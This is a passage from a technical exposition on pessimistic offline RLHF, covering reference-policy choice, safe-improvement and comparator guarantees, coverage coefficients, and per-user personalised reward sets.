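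Normalising reward models can also set the reference implicitly. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, train several reward models and normalise each one's outputs before averaging them, because the raw outputs differed little between good and bad steps. If normalising shifts each model's outputs to average zero on the data, the data become the reference. Rescaling the outputs also changes the size of the reward differences, which the Bradley-Terry model does infer from how often people choose each option. If one model scores A 0.4 above B and another scores it 1.2 above, rescaling can erase that disagreement.

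### The same intervals with different references

In the next table, the box of intervals stays the same and only the explicit reference changes. Two of the rows take their reference from the 104 comparisons. If the developer lists the two responses in each comparison in random order, the responses in either position are on average 50% B, 48% A and 2% C. The winning responses are 66% A, 31% B and 3% C.

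| Reference | Robust policy | Certified gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | Always A | 0.38 |
| Half A, half B | Always A | 0.19 |
| One side of the data, in random order | 98% A, 2% C | 0.19 |
| The preferred responses | 97% A, 3% C | 0.12 |
| Always A | Always A | 0 |
| Always C | Always C | 0 |

When the reference is half A and half B, always answering A gains half of A's advantage over B, which is at least 0.19. When the reference is "always C", always answering A has a worst gain of −3.81, and any use of A or B makes the worst gain negative. The robust policy therefore always answers C.

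The two references taken from the data produce an intermediate result. The robust policy replaces all of the reference's B with A, because A is better than B under every reward function in the set. It keeps the reference's small share of C unchanged, because replacing C with A could lose 3.81 per unit of probability and adding more C in place of A could lose 2.25. So where there is too little data to support a change in either direction, the robust policy matches the reference.

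A poorly measured reference therefore makes every alternative look risky. In the extreme case, the reference always gives response D, nobody has compared D with any other response, and the reward class includes functions that rank D best. The robust policy then also always gives D.

Ranking references by their certified gains would also be a mistake. The gains of 0.38 and 0.19 in the first two rows belong to the same policy, measured against different references. A developer who chose the reference with the highest certified gain would end up with a very poor one, such as random characters, because almost any policy is a large improvement on it.

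### Where the subtraction came from

Several lines of research subtract a baseline before taking a worst case, and they do so for different reasons. In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, wanted a learner that could do better than its teacher. In apprenticeship learning, a program watches an expert and tries to behave well without knowing the reward function. An earlier method, by Abbeel and Ng, made the program match the expert's average features. The program then did almost as well as the expert, but also almost as badly. Syed and Schapire had the program solve

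$$\max_{\psi} \min_{w} \big( w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E \big),$$

where $\mu(\psi)$ and $\mu_E$ are the expected feature totals of the program's policy and the expert's. The weights $w$ are unknown, but they are never negative and they sum to 1. If the program can improve on the expert in every feature, it is better whatever the weights are, and the method will find such an improvement.

They also cover the case where there is no expert by setting $\mu_E$ to zero, which makes the result depend on an arbitrary zero again. Suppose one driving policy scores 0.6 for speed and 0.2 for safety, and another scores 0.3 and 0.4. The best worst case comes from using the safer policy 80% of the time, which gives 0.36 on both features. If safety is instead recorded on a scale that starts 0.5 higher, the safety scores become 0.7 and 0.9, and the best worst case comes from using the faster policy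 every time. Yet the new scale doesn't change how any set of weights ranks the two policies. If the formula included an expert, the expert's safety score would also rise by 0.5 and cancel the change.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a baseline because the zero point of a reward function is arbitrary. They tried three in a small grid world where the robot meets lava that the designer never considered. The first gives the starting state a value of zero under every reward function, so a robot that is very uncertain about rewards tends to stay where it is. The second uses the average features of the behaviour that the designer's reward function produced in training. The third subtracts the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all trajectories' rewards. This acts as a soft maximum, so it compares a trajectory with the better ones available under the same reward function, and is closer to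 a measure of regret than to a gain over a fixed distribution. The training average did best in a preliminary comparison. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, and expect the right baseline to depend on the situation.

*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner that works from a fixed record of past behaviour. The record includes the rewards, so they have no free constant, but the long-run value of actions that rarely appear in the record is uncertain. The learner's one important setting, $\beta$, controls how closely its pessimistic value estimates must fit the record, and developers have no dependable way to choose it offline. The method subtracts the value of the policy that collected the data, which makes the lower bound exactly zero at that policy for every $\beta$.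 In theory, the learned policy is then no worse than the old one even if $\beta$ is badly chosen. Without the subtraction, the theory guarantees an improvement only for well-chosen values of $\beta$.

Their experiments broadly support this. On one simulated hopping task, the version with the subtraction beat the data-collecting policy for values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10, while the version without it did so only in a narrow range. When $\beta$ was tuned separately for each version and the best checkpoint was used, the version with the subtraction scored higher on 17 of 24 datasets, although many of the differences were tiny.

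Zhan and colleagues call the resemblance to this work superficial. They subtract a reference because preference data show only differences in reward. But the formulas have the same form, so a developer who subtracts a reference for one reason can also get the other benefit. Almost any known distribution will cancel a constant, and Zhan and colleagues allow an arbitrary one, but the reference can serve as a floor only if an available policy can match it.

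### Candidates for the reference

Zhan and colleagues advise using the distribution that supplied one of the two trajectories in each comparison. The robust policy should then do at least as well as that part of the data, for reasons given in the next section. A gain over this reference also resembles what people judged, since they compared each trajectory from this distribution with one from the other side.

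The developer's choice of side can matter. If the running example always listed B first, the first side would be "always B", and the robust policy would answer A with a certified gain of 0.38. The second side would be 96% A and 4% C. No policy has a positive worst gain over that mixture, so the robust policy would reproduce it, including the 4% C. If the order is random, both sides have the same distribution, so the choice doesn't matter. Another drawback is that the data may mix outputs from several old models, good and bad, and users might not value a promise to improve on that.

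The supervised starting policy, meaning the model before any training on preferences, is the easiest to use. Training begins from it, so the system can match it, and developers can sample as many responses from it as they can score. If people already use that model, "no worse than now" is a promise they can understand. Cheng and colleagues make the same argument about medicine, where they consider it ethical to deploy a new treatment policy only when doctors are confident that it is no worse than the existing one. The weakness of this choice is coverage, because public preference datasets often contain responses from other models. If the starting policy's responses are unlike any of those, the comparisons provide little information about its reward, and any departure from it will be hard to justify.

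Zhang and colleagues suggest using as the reference either preferred responses, which set a higher standard, or samples from the starting policy. They also compared their method with and without the reference, using judgements that combined GPT-4 with human labelling. The version with references won 74% of comparisons and lost 17% on a summarisation dataset. On a dialogue dataset, it won 36.5% and lost 30.5%. They attribute the difference between the datasets to the quality of the reference responses, which was high for the summaries and uneven for the dialogues.

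Some of that benefit may have little to do with the worst case. On the summaries, the robust method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 75% to 18%, but the margin narrowed to 55% to 39% when ordinary reinforcement learning also used references. The references seem to have helped ordinary training too, even though subtracting the reward of fixed reference responses cannot change which policy is best under a single reward function. Perhaps they made the reward signal less noisy.

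Using the preferred responses as the baseline also favours the people whose choices supplied most of them. If 69 people always choose A and 31 always choose B, the preferred responses are mostly A, and the 31 would prefer the rejected responses as their baseline, because those are mostly B.

Users would probably accept expert demonstrations more readily than any other baseline, but a system may be unable to match them. Suppose an expert's answer is between 0.5 and 2 units better than B, independently of the other rewards, and the model cannot write it. The best available policy is to answer A, and its worst gain over the expert is 0.38 − 2 = −1.62. Because this certified gain is negative, the system cannot guarantee that it will match the expert, and the developer can no longer offer expert performance as a guaranteed minimum.

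Cheng and colleagues' results on human demonstrations suggest that this happens in practice. In one dataset, people controlled a simulated hand to manipulate a pen. Their demonstrations scored 207.8, while the learned policy scored 79.3 despite the theoretical guarantee. Plain imitation of the demonstrations scored only 34.4. We would expect these scores if the policy class could not reproduce the demonstrators' behaviour, but a shortage of data could also cause them.

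Demonstrations are also expensive, and the developer has to estimate their average reward from the available sample. Syed and Schapire's formula requires about 4,800 demonstrations to estimate the averages of ten features to within 0.05 each with 95% confidence, if the features are scaled to lie between −1 and 1. For a thousand features, it requires about 8,500. For references drawn from the comparison data, Zhan and colleagues replace the expected reward with a sample average. This adds to their bound a term proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/N}$, which shrinks at the same rate in $N$ as the rest of the bound.

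A developer may also have a target policy that the robust policy should come close to. In the bound of Zhan and colleagues, the shortfall from the target is proportional to a coverage coefficient, which can be small when the reference is close to the target and is zero when the two coincide. If the developer chooses the target itself as an ambitious reference, the bound guarantees only that the robust policy is at least as good as that reference. For example, a developer who hopes that C is best could choose "always C" as the reference. The coefficient would be zero, and the robust policy would answer C every time, with only four comparisons as evidence.

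For most language models, the starting policy seems to be the sensible default reference, provided the comparisons include enough of its responses. If they do not, collecting comparisons of those responses would probably help more than switching to a reference that the data cover better but users care less about.

### The reference and the KL penalty

Papers on language models usually mean something else by "reference policy". They mean the initial policy in the KL penalty, and "anchor" is a clearer name for it. The objective of Zhang and colleagues contains both a reference and an anchor:

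$$\max_{\pi} \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big( J(\pi; r) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)] \Big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the anchor, their supervised starting policy, and $\beta$ is now the weight of the penalty. The reference sets the zero point from which the adversary measures reward, while the anchor limits how far the policy moves.

The KL penalty and the subtracted reference cannot replace each other. The penalty does not depend on the reward function, so when the adversary subtracts 1,000 from every reward, the penalty stays the same and the raw worst case is still unbounded. Subtracting a reference does not keep the policy close to that reference. With "always B" as the reference and no penalty, the robust policy in the running example never chooses B.

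Suppose the starting policy answers A half the time and B half the time, and serves as both reference and anchor. Without a penalty, the robust policy always answers A. With $\beta = 0.5$, it answers A 68% of the time, and its worst gain falls from 0.19 to 0.07. If the developer keeps the anchor but changes the reference to "always B", the policy still answers A 68% of the time, but its worst gain rises to 0.26 because it is measured against a worse policy.

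A mismatch between the anchor and the reference can also make the reference impossible to match. If the anchor stays the same and the reference is "always C", any use of C would make the KL penalty infinite, because the starting policy never answers C. The optimised policy again answers A 68% of the time, and its worst gain is −3.93. Using one model as both anchor and reference avoids this problem, because the starting policy then has zero gain under every reward function and incurs no penalty.

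One can also subtract the reference in the wrong place. In their theoretical analysis, Tu and colleagues subtract the reference's reward when they select the least favourable reward function, but not when they choose the policy. This makes no difference if all the policies are compared under the same reward function, but if the adversary responds to each policy with a different function, each function adds its own arbitrary constant and the policies' raw values aren't comparable.

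## What the robust policy guarantees for every reward in the set

With the reward set and the reference fixed, the robust policy has two provable guarantees. The safe-improvement guarantee is that it does at least as well as the reference under every reward function in the set. The comparator guarantee bounds how far it falls short of a chosen target policy under the true reward. Safe improvement can be proved in a few lines with very few assumptions. The comparator guarantee needs more assumptions, and its strength depends on how well the comparisons cover the target policy.

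### At least as good as the reference

Write the gain over the reference as

$$g(\pi; r) = J(\pi; r) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)],$$

and let $\hat\pi$ be the robust policy and $V$ the certified gain. The certified gain is the smallest gain of $\hat\pi$ over the set, so for every $r$ in the set

$$g(\hat\pi; r) \;\ge\; \min_{r' \in \mathcal{R}} g(\hat\pi; r') \;=\; V.$$

Now suppose that one of the available policies reproduces the reference distribution. Its gain is zero under every reward function, so its smallest gain is zero. The robust policy has the largest smallest gain of all available policies, so $V \ge 0$ and

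$$J(\hat\pi; r) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)] \quad \text{for every } r \in \mathcal{R}.$$

Zhan and colleagues obtain this inequality as a special case of their comparator guarantee, with the reference as the target. The direct proof requires less, because it doesn't assume that the data cover any target policy or that the rewards are bounded. The Bradley-Terry model matters only because the developer used it to build the set. But the guarantee applies to a user only if their true reward is in the set. If the set contains that reward with probability $1-\delta$, the guarantee holds with at least that probability.

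A single policy satisfies the inequality for every reward function in the set, so nobody has to find out which one is true. In the running example, with a slackness of 2 per pair, the certified gain of 0.38 over "always answer B" holds whatever C is worth. If the set contains the reward functions of several users, the policy is at least as good as the reference for each user. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds on this kind of analysis for users who each have their own reward function (see the next section).

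The first inequality in the proof shows that any policy's smallest gain over the set is a lower bound on its gain under every reward function in the set, even if the policy is not robust. A developer who stops training early therefore still has a valid lower bound, as long as they compute the minimum accurately. If the search misses the least favourable reward function, the reported bound will be too high.

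The guarantee concerns an average over prompts, so it can hold while some kinds of prompt get worse answers. Suppose half the prompts are medical and half are legal, and the developer can change the answers to either kind. Under one of the two reward functions in the set, the medical change is worth 2 and the legal change −0.5. Under the other, these values are swapped. Making only one change could lower the average reward by 0.25, but making both raises it by 0.75 under either function, so the robust policy includes both. Whichever function is true, the answers to half the prompts get worse by 0.5. A user who asks only legal questions could therefore be worse off than under the reference policy. To protect that user, the developer would have to compute the gain over that user's prompts.

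A positive gain also does not mean that the user will usually prefer the policy's response. If that response is 5 units better than the reference response 10% of the time and 0.3 units worse the rest of the time, the policy's gain is 0.23. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the user would still choose the reference response 52% of the time.

### How far the robust policy can fall short of a target

Matching the reference may not achieve much, so a developer will also want to know how the robust policy compares with a more ambitious target $\pi_{\text{tar}}$, such as the best policy for the user's true reward. Let $r_{\hat\pi}$ be the reward function in the set that gives the robust policy its smallest gain, and $r_{\text{tar}}$ the one that gives the target its smallest gain. The proof by Zhan and colleagues has five steps.

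1. **Subtract the reference from both policies.** Both expected rewards use the same reward function, so the subtraction cancels:

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}}; r^*) - J(\hat\pi; r^*) = g(\pi_{\text{tar}}; r^*) - g(\hat\pi; r^*).$$

This step needs no assumption.

2. **Replace the true reward by the worst one for the robust policy.** The robust policy's true gain is at least its smallest gain over the set, so

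$$g(\pi_{\text{tar}}; r^*) - g(\hat\pi; r^*) \le g(\pi_{\text{tar}}; r^*) - g(\hat\pi; r_{\hat\pi}).$$

The guarantee applies to the true reward only if that reward is in the set. The likelihood-based set contains it with high probability if the true reward belongs to the reward class, people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and the slackness is large enough.

3. **Switch to the target policy.** The robust policy maximises the smallest gain, so the target's smallest gain cannot be larger:

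$$g(\pi_{\text{tar}}; r^*) - g(\hat\pi; r_{\hat\pi}) \le g(\pi_{\text{tar}}; r^*) - g(\pi_{\text{tar}}; r_{\text{tar}}).$$

This assumes that the target is one of the available policies and that the developer has solved the max-min problem exactly. If the solution's smallest gain is 0.1 below the best possible, the bound rises by 0.1.

4. **Relate the remaining error to the data.** The right-hand side now involves only the target. It is the amount by which $r_{\text{tar}}$ underrates the target's advantage over the reference. By the definition of the coverage coefficient $C$, this is at most $C$ times the root-mean-square error of $r_{\text{tar}}$ on reward differences in the data. The assumption is that $C$ is finite.

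5. **Bound the error on the data.** Every reward function in the set has a small average squared error on those differences, with the bound given in the section on building the set. That bound assumes independently drawn comparisons and bounded rewards.

Steps 1 to 3 bound the robust policy's shortfall against a target response by the target's true advantage over B minus its lowest plausible advantage. Suppose that in the running example the best fit is exactly right, so A is 0.80 better than B and C is 1.10 better. The bound is then 0.80 − 0.38 = 0.42 with A as the target and 1.10 − (−1.00) = 2.10 with C as the target. The actual shortfalls are 0 and 0.30. The bounds are loose, but uncertainty about C doesn't affect the bound for A, and neither would a million other possible responses that nobody has ever compared.

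### The theorem and the amount of data it requires

Combining the five steps gives Theorem 1 of Zhan and colleagues. With the slackness they prescribe, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}}; r^*) - J(\hat\pi; r^*) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{c\, C^2 \kappa^2 \log\!\big(\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{G}}(1/N)/\delta\big)}{N}}.$$

The left-hand side is the robust policy's shortfall from the target under the true reward. On the right, $N$ is the number of comparisons and $C$ is the coverage coefficient for this target, reference and reward class. As before, $\kappa$ is one over the smallest slope of the logistic function across the allowed reward differences, $\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{G}}(1/N)$ measures the size of the reward class, and $\delta$ is the error probability. The constant $c$ does not depend on the problem.

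Apart from the slow growth of the logarithm, halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons, and so does keeping the same bound when the target's coverage coefficient or the slope constant $\kappa$ doubles. For rewards between 0 and 5, $\kappa$ is about 150, so $\kappa^2$ is about 22,600. For rewards between 0 and 1, $\kappa^2$ is about 26. If $c$ and $C$ are 1, the logarithm is 10, and the shortfall can be at most a tenth of the reward range, the formula gives about 26,000 comparisons for the narrower range and 905,000 for the wider one.

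This large constant probably exaggerates the difficulty for most datasets, because the proof uses the flattest part of the logistic curve for every pair, even if most pairs are close. When response A's reward is 0.80 higher than response B's, one over the slope is 4.7. The large constant is realistic only for pairs where people almost always choose the same response. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) aims to avoid exponential growth with the reward range by collecting new comparisons in rounds during training, which is impossible with a fixed dataset.

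A developer who sets the slackness $\zeta$ by hand can still use the argument. Two lemmas in the proof by Zhan and colleagues imply that, if the true reward is in the set, the shortfall is at most a constant times

$$C\kappa \sqrt{\frac{\zeta + \log(\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{G}}(1/N)/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Making the set larger than necessary therefore weakens the comparator guarantee only gradually, but both proofs fail if the true reward is outside the set. Cheng and colleagues prove two similar guarantees for data with recorded rewards. One is that the new policy improves on the old policy. The other is that it competes with the best policy that the data cover, and only this guarantee needs a well-chosen degree of pessimism.

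Theorem 1 describes a rate and does not forecast the shortfall. Nobody has given a value for $c$, and the coverage coefficient depends on the unknown true reward. Even with $c$ set to 1, the bound is useless in the running example. With rewards between 0 and 5 and a logarithm of 13.6, it limits the shortfall from A to about 56, although no shortfall can exceed 5. The developer can compute the certified gain, however, because once the data, slackness and reference are fixed, it is the value of an optimisation problem with no unknown quantities. The theorem is more useful before the data are collected, since it shows which policies will need many more comparisons than others.

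That optimisation problem may be too hard to solve. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls optimisation over these confidence sets intractable for general function classes. It offers an efficient algorithm instead and proves a bound on how much data the algorithm needs, provided that the target policy's trajectories are not too rare in the data.

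### The coverage coefficient

For a reward function $r$, let

$$e_r(\tau_0, \tau_1) = \big(r^*(\tau_0) - r^*(\tau_1)\big) - \big(r(\tau_0) - r(\tau_1)\big)$$

be its error on a reward difference. Zhan and colleagues define the coverage coefficient as

$$C = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_{r \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau_0 \sim \pi_{\text{tar}},\, \tau_1 \sim \mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[e_r(\tau_0,\tau_1)\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\tau_0 \sim \mu_0,\, \tau_1 \sim \mu_1}\big[e_r(\tau_0,\tau_1)^2\big]}}\right\},$$

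where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the distributions that supplied the two sides of each comparison. The denominator is the typical size of the error on the data. The numerator is the average error when the target's trajectories take the place of one side and the reference's trajectories take the place of the other. A coefficient of 10 means that a reward function with a typical error of 0.1 on the data could underrate the target's advantage over the reference by 1.

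The numerator is positive when $r$ underrates the target relative to the reference. Overrating the target does no harm here, because robust optimisation can miss a good target only if some plausible reward function underrates it.

When the target and the reference have the same distribution, the two halves of the numerator cancel for every $r$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{tar}}}[r^*(\tau) - r(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu_{\text{ref}}}[r^*(\tau) - r(\tau)] = 0.$$

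The coefficient is then zero, and Theorem 1 reduces to the safe-improvement guarantee.

For other targets, a ratio of probabilities gives a bound. Take $\mu_1$ as the reference, as Zhan and colleagues recommend, and let

$$C_{\text{tr}} = \max_\tau \frac{\text{probability of } \tau \text{ under the target}}{\text{probability of } \tau \text{ under } \mu_0}.$$

An average error is at most the root-mean-square error, and replacing $\mu_0$ by the target raises the mean squared error by a factor of at most $C_{\text{tr}}$. So $C \le \sqrt{C_{\text{tr}}}$.

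In the running example, suppose every comparison has B on the reference side, with A on the other side in 100 of 104 cases and C in 4, and that future comparisons would keep the same proportions. For the target "always A", $C_{\text{tr}}$ is 1.04 and the coefficient is at most 1.02. For "always C", $C_{\text{tr}}$ is 26 and the coefficient is at most 5.1. Getting the same bound on the shortfall takes 25 times as many comparisons for "always C" as for "always A", because people compare A with B 25 times as often as they compare C with B.

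A response D that never appears in the data makes the ratio infinite, but the coefficient can still be small if the reward class connects D to other responses. Suppose rewards are linear and D's features are halfway between those of A and B. Then D's advantage over B is half of A's, and D's coefficient is at most 0.51, which is lower than A's. So the same data can give very different guarantees for general and linear reward classes.

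For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues measure coverage by

$$\big\| \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{tar}}}[\phi] - v \big\|_{(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}},$$

where $v$ is a reference vector, which plays the part of the reference's average features. To show why $v$ matters, they use the earlier pair of responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), whose comparisons leave the first weight unknown. If $v$ is zero, the coverage measure for the (1, 1) response grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks. If $v$ is (1, 0), only the second feature remains and the measure is at most 1. They suggest using the feature vector that is most common in the data.

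Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form. With $d$ features and a large enough number $n$ of comparisons, no method can guarantee regret below a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ across all problems whose coverage measure is at most $\Lambda$. A better algorithm could improve the constants but not remove the dependence on coverage.

### Coverage of steps and coverage of whole trajectories

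In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the data include a reward for each step, it is often enough that each of the target's steps is reasonably common in the data. For each step, state and action, take the probability that the target reaches that state and takes that action at that step, and divide it by the corresponding probability in the data. Let $C_{\text{st}}$ be the largest of these ratios. Suppose the data come from a policy that chooses between two actions at random, ten times in a row, and the target always chooses the first action. The target's action has probability 1/2 in the data at every step, so $C_{\text{st}} = 2$. The target's whole trajectory has probability 1/1,024 in the data, so $C_{\text{tr}} = 2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

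Zhan and colleagues state the general case in Proposition 2. Over $H$ steps, a step-wise ratio of $C_{\text{st}}$ can occur with a trajectory ratio of $C_{\text{st}}^H$. Their proof uses an even more extreme example, in which the target's trajectory never occurs in the data, so the trajectory ratio is infinite.

If a target policy gives each token of a 500-token response 1.1 times the probability that the data distribution gives it, the trajectory ratio is about $5 \times 10^{20}$. The bound $C \le \sqrt{C_{\text{tr}}}$ is therefore useless for long responses, and any practical guarantee must come from the structure of the reward class.

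Theorem 2 of Zhan and colleagues shows that no analysis can replace $C_{\text{tr}}$ by $C_{\text{st}}$ in general, even if the reward is a sum of step rewards. In a two-step version of their example, the actions are $a$ and $b$, and the data contain only the trajectories $ab$ and $ba$, in equal numbers. One plausible reward function gives a point for each $a$, and the other gives a point for each $b$. Both recorded trajectories earn exactly one point under either function, so every comparison is a coin flip and carries no information. The best trajectory is $aa$ under one function and $bb$ under the other, with two points each. Any policy's shortfalls under the two functions add up to 2, so it falls at least one point short under one of them, however many comparisons people make and even though the step-wise ratio is only 2.

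The safe-improvement guarantee still holds in this example. With the data as the reference, the robust policy has a certified gain of zero and does exactly as well as the data under both reward functions. The comparator guarantee gives no useful bound, because the best policy's coverage coefficient is infinite.

Theorem 3 concerns reward functions that can depend on the whole trajectory in any way. It shows that the shortfall cannot in general shrink faster than a constant times

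$$\min\left\{C_{\text{tr}} - 1,\; \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{tr}}-1}{N}}\right\}.$$

The proof uses two trajectories, one with a known reward and one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. The second makes up a fraction $1/C_{\text{tr}}$ of the data. If that fraction is 1%, only about 2% of the comparisons pair the two trajectories, and the rest are uninformative. When $N$ is large, Theorem 1 nearly matches this lower bound in its dependence on $N$ and $C_{\text{tr}}$.

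A later paper, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), gives a more favourable result for rewards that add up over steps. It proves a lemma that uses step-wise ratios to bound the change from one trajectory distribution to another. For direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, the lemma gives data requirements that grow with state-action coverage instead of trajectory coverage. The conflict with Theorem 2 seems to come from how the data are generated. In the two-step example, the second action is always the opposite of the first, and a policy that looks only at the current state could not produce this pattern. If the two actions were independent, $aa$ would make up a quarter of the data, and comparing it with $ab$ would reveal which reward function is true.

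In the ten-step example, with the random data as the reference, the coverage coefficient for "always choose the first action" is 22.6 if the reward class contains every function of the trajectory, but 2.2 if it contains only sums of step rewards (the additive class). The additive class therefore needs about a hundredth of the comparisons for the same bound, and its smaller logarithm reduces that number further.

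Some tasks do not have this structure. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that, for additive rewards, learning from feedback on whole trajectories is worse than the lower bound for step-by-step feedback by only one factor of the number of steps. But for certain nonlinear outcomes, such as when a task succeeds only if every step does, it proves exponential lower bounds even when state-action coverage is constant. A mathematical proof that one wrong line invalidates is close to this nonlinear case, while a chatty answer whose good and bad sentences roughly offset each other is closer to the additive one.

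All of this assumes that the developer knows how states follow from actions. For a language model that writes a single response this is true, since each token is simply appended to the text, but it is false if a user or an external tool replies along the way. Theorem 4 of Zhan and colleagues covers unknown transitions by also taking the minimum over transition models that fit the data, which adds

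$$H r_{\max} \sqrt{\frac{c\, C_P^2 \log(H\mathcal{N}_P(1/N)/\delta)}{N}}$$

to the bound. $C_P$ measures how well the data cover the target's individual steps, and $\mathcal{N}_P$ is the size of the class of transition models. This term does not vanish when the target equals the reference, so the robust policy may now fall slightly short of the reference. A policy that reproduces the reference in reality may appear not to under one of the plausible transition models, and the certified gain can then be negative.

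### Why the nominal policy lacks these guarantees

Let $\pi_{\text{nom}}$ be the nominal policy, which maximises the fitted reward $\hat r$. Its shortfall from a target splits into three parts:

$$\underbrace{g(\pi_{\text{tar}}; r^*) - g(\pi_{\text{tar}}; \hat r)}_{\text{fit underrates the target}} + \underbrace{g(\pi_{\text{tar}}; \hat r) - g(\pi_{\text{nom}}; \hat r)}_{\text{never positive}} + \underbrace{g(\pi_{\text{nom}}; \hat r) - g(\pi_{\text{nom}}; r^*)}_{\text{fit overrates the nominal policy}}.$$

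Good coverage of the target keeps the first part small, but nothing limits the last part for the nominal policy. In the robust policy's proof, the corresponding part cannot be positive, because the smallest gain over the set never exceeds the true gain.

In the four-response example of Zhu and colleagues, two features have weights of −1 and 0.1, and a third feature is zero for every response.

| Response | Features | True reward |
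|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, and the last is between responses 2 and 3. Response 3 is better than response 2 by one unit, but people still prefer response 2 in that comparison 27% of the time. When they do, the fitted first weight is positive, and the fitted rewards of responses 1 and 2 are higher than those of the other two. With plenty of data, the fitted second weight is close to 0.1, so the nominal policy chooses response 1, which is a full unit worse than response 4. Its expected regret therefore stays near 0.27 however many times people compare responses 1 and 2, well above the proven minimum of 0.1.

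The pessimistic method uses a reference vector of zero here, which makes response 3 the reference. The data contain no comparisons involving response 4. But with linear rewards, the advantage of response 4 over response 3 is the second weight, which is also the advantage of response 1 over response 2. Thousands of comparisons between responses 1 and 2, both of them bad, therefore show how good response 4 is relative to response 3. Its coverage measure is close to 1.

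Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons, the fitted second weight is 0.10, and each weight has its own interval with a slackness of 2. The second weight is then between 0.06 and 0.14, while the first could still be −1 or lower even after response 2 won by chance. The robust policy chooses response 4, with a certified gain of 0.06. With fewer than about 1,600 comparisons, the second weight's interval would include zero, and the policy would stay with response 3 and lose only 0.1.

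The nominal policy fails for every sample size partly because the example never adds a second comparison between responses 2 and 3. If one comparison in a hundred were between those two, the nominal policy too would eventually find response 4. The example is still relevant to language models because new data usually include new responses that people have compared only once or twice.

Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee for a nominal policy in a setting where people compare single actions instead of whole trajectories. The policy picks the action with the highest fitted advantage, and its shortfall shrinks with more data if near-ties between actions are rare. But the coverage condition is stricter, because the policy could pick an overrated alternative in any state the optimal policy visits. The data must therefore cover every alternative action in those states as well as the optimal policy's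 own actions. For a language model that writes one token at a time, the comparisons would have to cover the whole vocabulary at every point of a good response.

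## From one uncertain reward to many users

The guarantees in the last section apply to one true reward. A deployed language model has many users with different true rewards, so the developer must decide whether to train a policy for each user or one policy for everybody. Separate policies avoid conflicts between users, but each user supplies only a few comparisons. If everybody shares one policy, a change that suits one user may harm another, which limits what the developer can promise.

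### One policy for each user

Learning a user's reward function from that user's comparisons alone would take far more comparisons than most people will make. Park and colleagues therefore assume that all users judge responses by the same features and differ only in the weight they give to each. User $i$'s reward is

$$r_i(\tau) = \theta_i^\top \psi(\phi(\tau)).$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is a vector of $d$ raw features from a pretrained model, $\psi$ compresses them into $k$ shared features, with $k$ much smaller than $d$, and $\theta_i$ holds user $i$'s weights. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related framework called PAL and compares it with the models political scientists use to place people in a shared space of opinions.

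The algorithm fits the shared features and everyone's personal weights together, by maximum likelihood on all the comparisons. It then builds a joint reward set $\mathcal{R}$. Each member of this set is a list of reward functions, one per user, that all use the same shared features. A list belongs to the set if its reward differences are close to the fitted ones, in mean square, on every user's own comparisons. Finally, the algorithm solves a separate max-min problem for each user:

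$$\hat\pi_i = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} g_i(\pi; r_i).$$

Here $g_i$ is the gain over user $i$'s own reference, which could be the version of the system they use now. The problem contains only $r_i$, so no other user's taste enters it. Other users' comparisons still matter because they narrow the range of plausible shared features. If the joint set contains the true rewards and the system can match every reference, each user does at least as well as under their own reference.

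### What each user's bound depends on

In this section, $N$ is the number of users and $N_p$ is the number of comparisons from each. Theorem 3.1 of Park and colleagues gives the comparator guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every user's shortfall from their own target policy satisfies

$$J(\pi_{i,\text{tar}}; r_i^*) - J(\hat\pi_i; r_i^*) \le C_i \sqrt{c\,\big(E_{\text{shared}} + E_{\text{own}} + \lambda B^2\big)},$$

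where the two error terms are

$$E_{\text{shared}} = \frac{\xi^2\kappa^2}{\eta^2} \cdot \frac{k \log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{N N_p}, \qquad E_{\text{own}} = \frac{\xi^2}{\eta^2} \cdot \frac{k + \log(N/\delta)}{N_p}.$$

The proof follows the same five steps as the single-reward proof. $C_i$ is the coverage coefficient for user $i$'s target and reference, $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the joint reward class, $B$ bounds the length of the personal weights, and $\lambda$ is a positive number the developer can make small. The constants $\xi$, $\kappa$ and $\eta$ depend on the curve that links rewards to choices, and $\xi$ is at most 1 for the logistic curve.

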